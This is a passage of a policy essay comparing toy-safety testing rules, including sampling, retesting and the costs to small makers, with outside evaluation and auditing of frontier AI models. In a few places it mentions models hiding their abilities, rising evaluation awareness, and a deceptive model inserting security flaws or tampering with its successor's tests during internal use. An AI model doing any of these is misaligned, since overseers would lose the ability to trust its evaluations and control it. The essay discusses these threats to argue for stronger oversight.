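For frontier AI, both arguments favor outside testing. AI has few tests with clear pass marks, and the EU would send a toy in that situation to a notified body. AI developers also have strong commercial reasons to read an unclear result in their favor. Yet the EU's code of practice excuses an AI developer from outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator, whereas a toy maker in the same position could not sell the toy.

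### Who tests AI models, and on whose terms

Most outside testers of AI models work by agreement with the developer. The table compares their terms with those of a toy laboratory and those of the audits Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Tester | Who selects it | Who pays | Access | Who can redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy laboratory | Manufacturer or importer | Manufacturer or importer | Samples of the toy | The CPSC can demand the full test records |
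| UK AI Security Institute | The government, but the developer has to cooperate | Taxpayers | Varies, and has included models with safeguards off | The institute publishes results itself, under terms that may vary |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear for the current arrangement | Similar to an employee's, for six METR staff | Anthropic, within narrow limits |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | Unclear | Within a scope agreed with each assessor | OpenAI, for confidential information |
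| Proposed AI audits | The developer, under standard terms | Probably the developer at first | Depends on the level of assurance | The public version can omit sensitive details |

Government institutes do not need the developer's money, which removes the conflict that the Gujarat experiment addressed. But they can have political conflicts. A government that wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a result that delays one of their models. Under the toy rules, even a 1% government stake is a reason to examine a laboratory's independence. By that standard, a testing center whose officials report informally to a White House office would need close examination. Government institutes also need the developer's cooperation.

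In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, a clear improvement on the ten days of remote access that METR had for Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR staff members have access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

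Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, a comparison that fits their access better than their authority. US bank examiners work for regulators, and a bank cannot send them away for being too critical, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Even narrow redactions can remove much of the evidence behind a finding. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but readers had to take METR's conclusion largely on trust.

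Under toy law, a laboratory does not have to publish its test records, but it must keep them for at least five years and give them to the CPSC on request. The same rule would work for AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar one, in which auditors would publish a summary and give the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator. A developer could then protect its research without being the only one to decide what stays secret.

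In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. With four organizations, OpenAI can draw on different kinds of expertise, and all four would be less likely to miss the same problem. But OpenAI agrees the scope with each one, so a risk outside all four scopes might get no external scrutiny. Delays can matter too, because if a report came out a month after a model's release, customers would already be using the model.

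Changing who pays would not be enough to make these testers independent. METR's work on Mythos 5.1 was unpaid, but it still depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and a developer that dislikes a tester's conclusions can offer less access next time. METR has nonetheless publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report. A smaller or newer organization might be more careful, because losing access to one of the few frontier developers could end much of its work. A toy laboratory that loses a client, by contrast, can find another among thousands of toy makers.

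So an AI law modeled on the Gujarat experiment would need to give testers a right of access, as well as pay them from a central fund. Such a fund would be easier to run than one for toys, because only about five developers would have to contribute. A regulator could assign the testers and have a second team repeat some evaluations, although disagreements between the teams would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where everyone measured pollution with the same equipment and procedures.

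### How much confidence an AI audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" showing how far readers can rely on an audit. At the first level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge one system. The paper describes this level as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

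The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but this would require the company's cooperation and technical methods that don't exist yet. With its current access at Anthropic, METR appears closer to the second level than it was in its work on Mythos 5.1, though that depends on how much of the company its staff examine.

Toy certificates don't need levels like these, because every accepted laboratory runs the same test on a physical sample. For AI, "independently evaluated" could mean a few days of remote access or months inside the company. Labeling each review with its level would be useful even without a law, since it would stop a developer from presenting a shallow review as a deep one.

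The paper also proposes rules to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would have to wait before starting the new job. Developers now usually write a separate contract for each assessment, and the public rarely sees the terms. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. The paper does not settle who should pay, but it calls for urgent work on ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

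Developers' own testing teams need rules too, because they still do most of the testing. Regulators could start with the requirements for firewalled laboratories, which would be inexpensive to apply. A regulator could require an AI company to show whom its evaluators report to, train them each year on resisting pressure, and give them a confidential way to report it. These rules would make it riskier for a manager to ask for a more convenient result, although an in-house team would still not be independent.

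### Whether there are enough testers to accredit

There are so few frontier AI developers that a dozen or so testing organizations might be enough. But developers keep turning to the same few. METR is embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could lead it to misjudge two of the leading developers at once. The White House accord will increase demand for auditors. Accounting and security firms could probably check many of the companies' internal controls, but fewer organizations can judge whether a model is hiding its abilities.

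Brundage and colleagues consider expanding the auditing industry quickly without losing quality one of the most urgent challenges. They recommend an accreditation program with different tiers and specialties. They also want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modeled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies. The CPSC's experience supports the second idea. Accreditation bodies caught some bad laboratories, but the CPSC was slow to act because no one at the agency was routinely looking for them.

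More fundamentally, accreditation bodies would not yet know what to check. They accredit a toy laboratory for named methods, such as the CPSC's procedure for measuring lead in paint, and can examine whether its staff follow them. Experts have not agreed on a method for most AI risks. An accreditation body could still assess whether an AI tester keeps confidential material secure, documents its work and avoids conflicts of interest, but a tester could meet these requirements and still be bad at finding dangerous abilities.

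A regulator could start with the areas where tests are most developed, as the CPSC did when it phased in its requirements one safety rule at a time. Hacking would be a sensible first choice because the regulator could check testers' skill fairly easily, by giving several teams the same model and the same simulated network and seeing which of them can get the model to break in. Biological risks would take longer, and a tester accepted for hacking could not approve a model's biological safeguards. Until enough testers qualified in an area, government institutes could do the testing, if the law gave them access to the models.

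## When a product must be tested again

A laboratory report describes only the samples the laboratory received, but a factory may make the same toy for years. The CPSC's 2011 rule therefore requires third-party testing before the first sale, after a material change, and periodically for as long as production continues.

### The three occasions

According to the CPSC's *Initial Testing*, an accepted laboratory must test samples from the first production batch before the first sale. If one sample fails, the Code of Federal Regulations bars the firm from certifying the toy until it has found and dealt with the cause, even if the other samples passed.

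A material change is one that a careful manufacturer knows, or should know, could affect whether the toy meets the rules. It may involve the design, the manufacturing process or the source of a part. The CPSC's *Material Change Testing* gives the example of a painted wooden car. If the manufacturer switches to another paint supplier, only the paint needs a new test. If it switches to another supplier of metal axles, the whole car may need retesting, because the small-parts ban applies to the finished toy. Moving production to a different factory also requires new tests and a new certificate.

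Manufacturers asked the CPSC about many less obvious changes, and the agency answered in the Federal Register (2011). A new cleaning solvent does not require a test if it contains no lead or banned phthalates. A new employee usually does not require one either, but might if the product depends on skilled handwork. Replacing a sweater's metal buttons with wooden ones removes the need for a lead test, but the new buttons may need a small-parts test.

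The manufacturer decides whether a change is material. One company complained that "either you will always test or you take a big risk". The CPSC kept the definition general because it could not anticipate every change to every product, and it warned firms that they could not avoid responsibility through "willful ignorance".

Periodic tests catch changes that nobody chose to make, such as the gradual wear of a metal die used to cast parts. The maximum interval between tests depends on how closely the manufacturer monitors its own production.

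| Longest interval between third-party tests | What the manufacturer must do |
|---|---|
| One year | Write a plan that lists the tests, how often they happen and the number of samples |
| Two years | Run its own production checks, including some actual testing, and explain in writing why they are good enough |
| Three years | Test regularly at a laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, using the same methods as for certification |

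The laboratory for the three-year option can be the manufacturer's own and does not need CPSC acceptance. The two-year option allows other test methods, but a computer simulation alone does not qualify. The CPSC said it allowed the longer intervals because these firms have more information about their products, not because testing is expensive. If a firm's own checks prove inadequate, the agency can return the firm to the one-year schedule.

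These are maximum intervals. A firm should test more often if its results vary widely or come close to a legal limit, if customers complain, or if a faulty toy could cause serious injury. According to the CPSC's *Periodic Testing*, toys made only in production runs shorter than a year generally need no periodic tests. An importer that knows little about how a factory works may have to test every shipment as if it were a new product.

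### How many samples are enough

The rule requires a manufacturer to test enough samples to have "a high degree of assurance" that its toys comply. The CPSC defines this as an "evidence-based demonstration of consistent performance", drawing on what the manufacturer knows about the product and how it is made. Several commenters wanted a number instead, such as 95% statistical confidence, which would be easier to enforce. The agency refused, partly because a small manufacturer might have to test everything it made.

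A simple calculation supports the CPSC. If 1% of a very large production run is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen toys all pass is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when *n* is 299. A manufacturer would therefore need 299 passing toys to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were faulty. A business that made only 300 toys would still have to test 189 of them for the same confidence, and the drop, pull and twist tests can ruin a toy.

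A manufacturer can replace some of this testing with knowledge of its factory. Die casting produces nearly identical parts, so it requires fewer samples than assembly by hand. The CPSC's guidance suggests that one sample may be enough for 1,000 units but not for 1,000,000. This flexibility is reasonable, but it makes the rule harder to enforce, because the agency has to show that a manufacturer used poor judgment, not just that it tested too few toys.

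The CPSC also removed a reference to industry sampling standards that use an "acceptable quality level". A manufacturer might have taken the reference to mean that a certain percentage of its toys did not have to comply with the law.

The 2008 Act required periodic tests of "random samples", and the CPSC proposed that every toy should have an equal chance of selection. In an August 2011 amendment, Congress replaced "random" with "representative" and told the agency to look for ways to cut testing costs. Congress probably changed the word because manufacturers had complained about practical problems with random selection. A factory that ships toys as it makes them can't wait until the end of the year to choose samples from everything it produced.

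Manufacturers can still choose samples at random, but the CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification Regarding Representative Samples* (2012) also allows other methods that give them reason to believe the untested toys are like the tested ones. A sample from a well-mixed container of paint, for example, can represent the whole container. One commenter wanted a sample to count as representative if the manufacturer knew of no important difference between it and the other toys. The CPSC rejected this because a manufacturer that has not looked for differences will not know of any.

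The same principle would be useful for AI when outsiders test an early snapshot, as METR did before Anthropic's November release. Under the CPSC's definition, Anthropic would have to give evidence that the snapshot was like the released model in the ways that mattered, rather than just say that it knew of no important difference.

### Whether periodic tests need an outside laboratory

The commissioners approved the rule 3–2, according to the CPSC's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011). Nord, who voted against it, argued that the Act did not require outside laboratories to do the periodic tests.

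Nord accepted that outside laboratories had to do the other two kinds of testing. The Act requires an outside laboratory to test samples that are identical to the product in all material respects, and a toy that has materially changed no longer matches the samples that passed. But an unchanged toy still matches them, and she read the section on periodic testing as leaving open who does the tests.

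Adler (2011), in *Further Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert Adler*, replied that the section's heading is "Additional Regulations for Third Party Testing", and that Congress had known of the CPSC's plan for more than a year and had not objected when it amended the Act. He had also pointed out in his earlier statement that the same sentence covers periodic tests and tests after a material change, so it would be strange to require an outside tester for only one of them.

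The argument from the single sentence is weaker than it looks, because Nord had a separate legal basis for outside testing after a material change. The majority still has the better case, because of the heading and because Congress did not object, though the Act could have been clearer.

In her 2012 testimony, Nord also proposed that manufacturers focus on the riskier parts of their products and be allowed to use their own tests and production controls. The majority had already accepted part of this idea by offering longer intervals to firms that test their own products. This compromise is sensible because an outside test once a year cannot cover every batch, and the Gujarat experiment showed how unreliable results can become without independent checks.

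The two commissioners also disagreed about penalties. Nord objected that the CPSC could take action against a firm for missing a test even if its toys were safe. Adler compared this to giving a speeding ticket to a driver who has not yet caused an accident. His view would suit AI better, because the harm from a dangerous model might be too great for regulators to wait until it happens.

### One AI model over a year

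Under toy law, a change is material if it could affect whether the toy complies with the rules, so an AI version would first need rules for models to comply with. Suppose a law set thresholds for hacking, help with biological weapons, and deceptive behavior, and required safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them. Suppose also that a developer releases a model called Heron in January, after outside testers have tested it in all four areas. The table applies the toy rule to each later change to Heron, so testers repeat only the tests whose results the change could make worse.

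| Month | Change to Heron | Test required |
|---|---|---|
| February | A new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) asks for shorter answers | None |
| March | Heron gets tools for browsing the web and running code | Partial: hacking, biology and safeguards |
| May | The developer triples the reasoning budget, which limits how much Heron can work through before it answers | Partial: hacking and biology |
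| June | The developer loosens a filter that was blocking biology students' questions | Partial: biological safeguards |
| August | Further training improves Heron's programming | Full |
| October | A hospital company trains its own copy on medical records and sells access to it | Full, for that copy |
| December | No change since August | None until the following August |

Of the changes, the one in June is most like new paint on a toy car. The filter is separate from the model, so Heron's abilities are the same and the earlier tests of them still apply. When one model is sold with two levels of safeguards, as with Fable and Mythos, testers could measure its abilities once and test each set of safeguards separately.

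The effects of further training are much harder to isolate. The developer may only want to improve the model's programming, but training can change weights throughout the model, so the developer can't be sure which other behaviors will stay the same. Making Heron better at programming may also make it better at hacking. Even a minor version upgrade can affect behavior, as the rise in evaluation awareness from Mythos 5.1 to 5.2 suggests.

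The March and May changes don't alter the model, but they do affect what Heron can do. Such effects can be large, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The developer could avoid both retests by letting the January testers use more tools and a bigger reasoning budget than it planned to release. Later upgrades within those limits would then need no new test. Testing this way would also give a more accurate measure of the risk, because customers can add their own tools.

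System prompts are harder to regulate because a developer can change them at any time, and most changes are trivial. An instruction to give shorter answers needs no test, but an instruction to finish tasks without asking permission could make Heron more reckless and would justify a partial test. Toy makers have to record only the changes they consider material, so if they wrongly dismiss a change as immaterial, there may be no record of it. An AI developer should have to log every change and, if it doesn't test one, explain why. This would add little work, since software teams routinely keep such logs.

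The hospital company is like a toy maker that buys a part its supplier has already tested. The toy maker can rely on the supplier's result only if nothing it does afterward affects compliance. Training on medical records could weaken Heron's safeguards, so a strict rule would require a full test. But thousands of customers might modify the same model, and outside testers could not examine every copy.

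If the modified copy runs on the developer's computers, the developer could test it automatically, keep its own filters in place and send only worrying cases to outside testers. This would not work for a model that customers can download, because the developer can't control what happens after release. The tests before such a model is released should include attempts to train the safeguards away.

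### Whether an unchanged model needs periodic tests

Every copy of a given model version is the same, and a model does not wear out like a casting die, so testing one copy covers them all. The main sampling problem is how many times to try each attack. Suppose a method for bypassing Heron's safeguards works once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who tries it 299 times has about a 74% chance of never seeing it work, but if users tried it a million times, it would work about 1,000 times.

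Periodic tests would still be useful because testing methods improve. Someone may discover a new way around the safeguards, or testers with better tools may find abilities that the original testers missed. Several small changes could also add up to a large one, even if none justified a test on its own.

A yearly test would be too infrequent to keep up with new methods of attack on AI. Toy makers should consider testing more often when customers complain, and an AI rule could require a new test whenever someone reports a serious new method of attack. Quarterly tests would be a backup in case nobody reported one. As with toys, a developer that continuously ran the official tests itself could earn a longer interval between required tests, if outsiders sometimes checked its results.

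### The pressure of frequent releases

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the fall of 2026, an average of about 16 days between releases, as Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). A review as long as METR's two weeks with Mythos 5.1 would take up most of that gap, leaving little time for the testers to write a report or the developer to fix a problem.

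The CPSC lets a manufacturer test one product in place of a whole family if the products are the same in all material respects. Google probably could not use such a rule for Gemini 4. The Carbon version scored nine points higher than the earlier Argon version on an index of overall ability, according to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026). An improvement of that size could easily include greater skill at hacking.

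Outside testers could work on several models at once, and developers could give them access earlier. But testers with earlier access might evaluate a snapshot that differs from the final model. A two-stage test would reduce this problem. Testers would run the full set of tests on a late snapshot, then repeat a few of them on the final version. If the results differed by more than an agreed amount, the developer would have to delay the release and repeat the full set.

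Toy companies warned that tests after every material change would discourage them from improving their products. The CPSC replied that only changes that could make compliance worse would count as material. This answer would reassure AI developers less, because they may need to train a model further to fix a safety problem, and that training could require a full test. A toy company can stop selling a faulty toy while it tests the new version, but millions of people may be using a faulty model while the developer tests the fix.

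An AI rule should therefore let the developer release an urgent fix after a short test and complete the full test within a few weeks. If the model failed the short test, the developer would have to restrict or withdraw it.

### Testing before internal use

Adler wrote that Congress wanted the CPSC to be "the fence at the top of the hill", not an ambulance at the bottom. Testing toys before sale is early enough to prevent harm, but testing an AI model just before its release could be too late.

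The break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, and internal use carries risks too. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments may give the model access to valuable files and to the systems that train later models. A deceptive model could insert security flaws or tamper with its successor's tests. If the law applied only to sales, a developer that kept its most dangerous model for internal use would never have to test it.

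It would be better to link the tests to what the model can reach:

- **During training**, the developer would run short automatic tests each time it had used a set amount of additional computation. The toy rule has a similar option, because a manufacturer can schedule periodic tests by the number of units it has made.
- **Before internal use**, the model would have to pass tests for hacking and deceptive behavior on isolated computers. Only then could it connect to the internet or to the company's important systems.
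- **Before release**, testers would check the safeguards and repeat any earlier tests that later changes had made unreliable.

A large increase in the model's permissions inside the company would count as a material change, even if the model stayed the same.

OpenAI's alignment evaluation already works somewhat like this, but it is voluntary. The draft SAFE AI Act would require government testing before internal use.

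The main objection is that developers create many experimental versions that nobody uses for real work, and fully testing them all would slow research, including safety research. The rule should therefore exempt experiments on isolated computers and apply when a developer gives a model access to anything it could damage.

Such a rule would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can open a container of toys, but a regulator can't see which models a company's staff are using. Developers would have to record when each model gained access to important systems, and outside assessors would need the right to check those records against the systems themselves.

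## What mandatory testing cost toy makers of different sizes

A laboratory charges a toy maker much the same for each test or retest whether the maker sells 1,000 toys or 100,000. When the CPSC published its rule on continued testing in the Federal Register in 2011, it estimated the effect of these costs on three hypothetical firms of different sizes. Evidence from real toy makers supports part of that estimate, but most of this evidence comes from the businesses themselves, many of which were also going through a recession.

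### The bill for one toy

The CPSC took its testing prices from laboratories' price lists, invoices and public comments, not from a statistically valid survey. The prices are now 15 years old. The agency applied them to a toy with one metal part, two plastic parts and four paints.

| Test | Price range in 2011 | Price in the example | Number of tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in the metal part | $20 to over $100 | $50 | 1 | $50 |
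| Lead in plastic | $3 to $10 | $6 | 2 | $12 |
| Phthalates in plastic | $100 to $350 | $225 | 2 | $450 |
| Lead in paint | $8 to $17 | $13 | 4 | $52 |
| Other heavy metals in paint | $60 to $190 | $125 | 4 | $500 |
| Mechanical tests, including use and abuse | $50 to $245 | $50 | 1 | $50 |
| **Total for one round** | | | | **$1,114** |

Lead was the main chemical concern behind the 2008 Act, but testing for it accounts for only $114 of this total, while phthalates and the other heavy metals account for $950. Laboratories can measure lead in plastic and paint cheaply with X-ray fluorescence, which identifies elements by the X-rays they give off. A laboratory can check 10 to 30 plastic parts an hour this way, at a cost of about $100. Metal parts need slower chemical analysis, and a chemist may test only a few a day.

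The total is only a rough guide because the prices vary so much. Testing the same toy would cost from $548, if every price were at the bottom of its range, to about $1,900, if every price were at the top.

One round of tests is also unlikely to be enough. CPSC staff had found children's shoes where one sample met the lead limit and another of the same shoe did not. In its example, the agency assumed four rounds a year, at a total cost of $4,456. That excludes shipping, paperwork and the toys that the laboratory destroys, which one commenter said could add 15% to 50% to the laboratory's charges. Nord later attributed that range to CPSC staff, but in the published rule the agency attributes it to the commenter.

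### Three firms making the same toy

The CPSC assumed that each firm received $4 per toy, because the average toy sold in shops for $7 to $8. Each round of tests used up two toys, and recordkeeping took five hours per product at $36.43 an hour.

| | Large firm | Middle firm | Smallest firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different products | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Toys made per product each year | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
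| Yearly revenue | $400,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Laboratory tests | $4,456,000 | $445,600 | $4,080 |
| Toys used up in testing | $32,000 | $3,200 | $320 |
| Recordkeeping | $182,150 | $18,215 | $1,822 |
| Total cost | $4,670,150 | $467,015 | $6,222 |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 1.2% | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Cost per toy | 5 cents | 47 cents | 62 cents |

The large and middle firms both pay about $4,670 per product. The large firm sells 100,000 toys of each product and the middle firm only 10,000, so the middle firm pays ten times as much per toy. The middle firm's total bill is smaller because it has fewer products, but having fewer products also reduces its revenue. The burden therefore depends on how many toys a firm sells of each product.

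The smallest firm pays $102 per round of testing because the CPSC assumed it qualified for a partial exemption. It still has to test its four paints for lead and the toy for small parts. Without the exemption, testing would cost it more than $46,000 a year, which exceeds its entire revenue.

The CPSC put a typical profit at 5% of revenue, or 20 cents on a $4 toy. A new cost of 1% of revenue would take 4 cents, or a fifth of that profit. The large firm would lose nearly a quarter of its profit, while the middle firm would go from earning 20 cents on each toy to losing about 27. On the same assumptions, a $4 toy has to sell about 23,000 units a year for a 5% profit to cover its testing, and about 117,000 for testing to fall to 1% of revenue.

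If the smallest firm received a higher price of $50 per toy, testing would take only about 2% of its revenue. Many handmade toys are expensive, so the lower price in the example probably exaggerates the burden on some craftspeople.

It may also understate the advantage of size. Large manufacturers can negotiate discounts, and those with their own accredited laboratories can wait up to three years between outside tests. Mattel got permission to certify toys at its own laboratories while small toy makers had to pay outside ones, a disparity that Reason's *Plastic Politics* criticized. Many larger companies were already testing before 2008, so part of the large firm's $4.7 million would not have been a new expense.

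Other assumptions could make the estimates too high. The rule does not require four rounds for every toy, and some firms can spread the cost of testing a paint or plastic across several products. But the CPSC did not dispute the basic pattern, and it concluded that the rule would have a "significant adverse impact on a substantial number of small businesses".

### Businesses that closed

Small toy makers predicted closures before the testing requirements took full effect. In The Christian Science Monitor's *A new law hurts small toy stores and toymakers*, one said she had gone into business because of the Thomas recall and now expected the law to close her company. Dan Marshall, a shop owner in St. Paul, founded the Handmade Toy Alliance to campaign for changes. In MPR News' *Some small toy makers not happy with new toy-safety law* (2008), he said members supported the standards "100 percent"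 but that the way the law enforced them made sense only for large companies.

By December 2010, the Alliance had 592 member businesses and was keeping a list of "business casualties", which Senator Roger Wicker described at a hearing published as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Oversight of the Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011). Twenty-four small businesses on the list gave the Act as their reason for closing, and another 11 gave it as one of several reasons. A separate list, compiled by one company, named 22 small businesses that had dropped children's products.

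In *Handmade Toy Alliance Testimony*, Chuckas (2010) described two toy makers affected by mandatory testing. John Greco of New Jersey made a wooden airplane that sold for $110. The unfinished wood needed no lead test, but one round of mechanical tests would have destroyed 12 airplanes, worth $1,320 in total, and he would also have paid laboratory fees and shipping. He stopped making toys in September 2010. Curly Q Cuties, a Texas company, let children design their own fabric monsters online. Its owners decided to close at the end of 2010 because they could not afford to test every unique design.

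Both decisions came before the CPSC began to enforce outside testing to F963 at the end of 2011. The owners were reacting to price quotes and an approaching deadline, not to bills they had already paid. Some businesses in this position might have survived if they had known that in August 2011 Congress would excuse the smallest firms from many of the tests.

The Alliance's later list, which Nord attached to her 2012 testimony, named 46 retail businesses "altered or closed" because of the Act. It did not separate shops that had closed from those that had changed what they sold. One of the 46 was euroSource, a Pennsylvania importer whose owner, Randy Hertzler, had feared in 2010 that he would have to close the next year. The company was still sending comments to the CPSC a decade later.

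These lists rely on business owners' explanations of their own decisions, and an organization that wanted to change the law compiled or publicized most of them. The owners may well have been right, but the recession of 2008 and 2009 makes it hard to check whether the law caused their problems. A mattress trade association that complained to the CPSC about testing costs also reported that its industry's sales had fallen by nearly 20% from 2007 to 2009, and that producers of every size had closed or cut back. A toy shop that closed in 2009 might have done so because suppliers left the market after the Act, because customers bought less during the recession, or for both reasons.

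Federal law requires agencies to review rules that have a large impact on small businesses. CPSC's 2021 *Section 610 Rule Review of 16 CFR Part 1107* found that testing was still a significant burden for many small firms, but found no evidence that it had disproportionately driven them out of the industry. Small firms made up more than 98% of US manufacturers of dolls, toys and games in 2017, the same as in 2008. CPSC staff reasoned that if small companies had left, the share of large ones would have risen.

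But that share would hardly change even if many small firms closed. If 98 of 100 firms are small and a quarter of the small ones close, small firms still make up about 97% of those that remain. The category is also broad, because a manufacturer with up to 500 employees generally counts as small.

The number of firms is better evidence. The relevant industries had only slightly fewer manufacturers in 2017 than in 2008, so if many closed, new firms must have replaced most of them. But this count excludes businesses without employees. According to the Handmade Toy Alliance (2011), half of its members were micro-sized businesses, many of which had no employees. Businesses without employees became more common over the decade, though staff connected the increase with online marketplaces. Some small toy makers probably did close because of the Act, but there is little sign that it permanently reduced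 the number of small firms.

No published econometric study appears to have isolated the Act's effect on prices or on firms entering or leaving the market. Researchers could compare makers of children's products with makers of similar products for adults, who went through the same recession but didn't have to have their products tested by outside laboratories. Without such a comparison, nobody can say how many of the closures on the Alliance's lists would have happened anyway.

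### European toys

Nord's attachment also named 25 manufacturers in the European Union, most of them German, that had limited or ended their exports to the United States, again without showing which had stopped completely. The problem for a small European toy maker was having to follow two systems. It could often certify a toy itself for sale in Europe, but an American importer needed test results from an accepted laboratory.

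EuroSource told the CPSC in its comments for the 2021 review that it had considered importing handmade German dolls, with sales of no more than 100 per design. Testing would have cost at least $2,350 per design, or $23.50 per doll, so it decided not to import them. European toys that had once made up 44% of Hertzler's sales had already disappeared from the US market by 2010, according to Chuckas.

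CPSC staff replied that US imports of German dolls, toys and games had grown from $55 million in 2011 to $69 million in 2019. This shows that German toys in general did not leave the American market in those years, but it does not contradict EuroSource. The figures start three years after the Act, so they would not include companies that left before 2011. They also do not separate exporters by size, so a few large manufacturers could have grown while small workshops withdrew.

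Imports from all countries were almost unchanged, at $20.06 billion in 2009 and $20.13 billion in 2019. Staff took this to suggest that the rules had not reduced imports. But the figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real value of imports fell, and the comparison starts in a recession year. The figures don't show whether testing contributed to the decline.

Some importers wanted the CPSC to accept European test results. Its staff found that the European and American methods often specified different conditions, which made their results hard to compare. Even if the agency had recognized a European test as equivalent, the law would still have required a CPSC-accepted laboratory to carry it out.

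### Products that disappeared

There is better evidence that companies dropped products with low sales. One small maker of wooden toys and gifts told the CPSC that in 2008 it had expected to pay $1 million for each cycle of tests on its roughly 1,000 products. That is about $1,000 per product, close to the $1,114 in the CPSC's example. The company later cut its costs sharply by testing materials used in several products only once, but it still discontinued "many products that were low volume and design outliers", for reasons it said were unrelated to safety. Most of its new products now extend existing designs so that they can share tests.

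Other industries reported the same effect. Several crib suppliers said that small companies selling custom cribs had left the market because of the testing rules and new crib standards. In the trade association's jewelry and accessory survey that Nord cited, 24% of respondents had substantially reduced their children's range and 16% had stopped selling children's products.

This evidence is also self-reported, but it is more convincing than the lists of closures because it matches what the CPSC predicted in 2011 and follows from how testing costs work. Even a financially healthy company may drop a product that no longer makes money. CPSC staff calculated that even a $200 test would take more than 1% of the revenue from a $25 toy unless the company sold over 800 a year.

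Staff thought only one change in the market was almost certainly due to the rules, the removal of products that could not be shown to comply through outside testing. These would include dangerous toys, but also safe ones whose sales were too low to cover the cost of testing. The CPSC had warned in 2011 that the rule could discourage firms from making products for small groups of customers, such as children with special needs.

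For AI, a fixed cost per model would burden the largest developers least, because they sell a few models to millions of people. It would be much harder on companies that adapt a model for a few customers, such as the hospital company in the Heron example. If each adapted copy needed a full outside evaluation, companies would probably drop the most specialized copies first, even if those copies were safe and useful.

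### Tests that the law did not require

Some manufacturers pay for the same test more than once because different retailers want results from different laboratories. One commenter on the 2011 rule told the CPSC that retailers were sending manufacturers to as many as four laboratories. Nord said that large retailers did this because they worried about liability, and that a manufacturer with five retailers might have to run the same test on one product five times.

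The extra cost depends on how many rounds of tests each retailer requires. Suppose four retailers each insist on a different laboratory. If each accepts one round, the middle firm in the CPSC's example could divide its usual four rounds among the laboratories and pay no more than before. If each requires all four, the firm's laboratory bill would rise from $445,600 to about $1.8 million, or 45% of its revenue.

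The CPSC told the commenter that retailers could rely on a manufacturer's certificate if an accepted laboratory had done the tests. But they do not have to. In the 2021 review, one company said it had trouble getting an online retailer to accept tests done on component parts. Staff replied that the agency could not make retailers accept them, and that retailers could demand additional tests or particular laboratories.

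These complaints show that duplicate testing happens but not how common it is. It is also unclear how much of it results from the Act, because some large retailers were testing toys before 2008. Retailers have their own reasons to test, since selling a dangerous toy may lead to lawsuits and lost customers. Some accepted laboratories have also issued false reports, so a second test is not always a waste of money.

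### Prices and the cost of unsafe toys

In the jewelry and accessory survey, 92% of respondents said they had raised prices because of the Act, but the published results do not include the size of the increases. Adler noted that a fellow commissioner and a commenter had claimed price increases of 15% to 50% for children's products in general. He objected that they gave no facts or sources that CPSC staff could check.

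Judging by the CPSC's example, price increases of 15% or more look unlikely for mass-market toys and are plausible mainly for toys that sell in small numbers. The large firm could recover its whole testing cost by charging about 5 cents more for a toy that sells for $7 or $8. The middle firm would need to charge 47 cents more, and it might lose customers to the large firm if it did.

Defenders of the Act argue that toy prices before 2008 were too low because they left out the cost of unsafe toys. That cost fell partly on families, when a child swallowed a magnet or absorbed lead, and partly on companies. Rachel Weintraub of the Consumer Federation of America told the 2010 Senate Commerce Committee hearing that testing before sale would benefit manufacturers by preventing costly recalls. Adler also expected fewer complaints and lower legal costs.

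Toy sales also fell at companies that had not recalled anything. At Christmas 2007, their sales were about 25% lower than in 2005, according to *The Consumer Response to the 2007 Toy Recalls*, a research summary published by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Sales of other products, such as books and video games, were generally not falling, which suggests that the recalls had made parents wary of toys in general. From May to the end of 2007, an index of toy companies without recalls lost 7.6% of its stock market value, compared with 25.6% for companies with recalls.

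A loss on that scale can be large compared with the cost of testing. Suppose the large firm in the CPSC's example makes half its sales at Christmas and those sales fall by a quarter, costing it $50 million in revenue. If it has not yet made the unsold toys, the lost profit might be only $2.5 million, or about half a year's testing costs. If it has already made them and cannot sell them later, it could lose nearly the whole $50 million, which would pay for more than ten years of testing. Whether testing is worth the money to such a firm depends on how often a crisis like 2007 would otherwise happen and how many of the recalls testing would prevent.

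The CPSC did not do a full cost-benefit analysis. When two commenters asked for one, the agency replied that the law did not require it and that Congress had wanted the rule without unnecessary delay. This was a missed opportunity, because the agency had estimated the costs in some detail but never put a value on the benefits.

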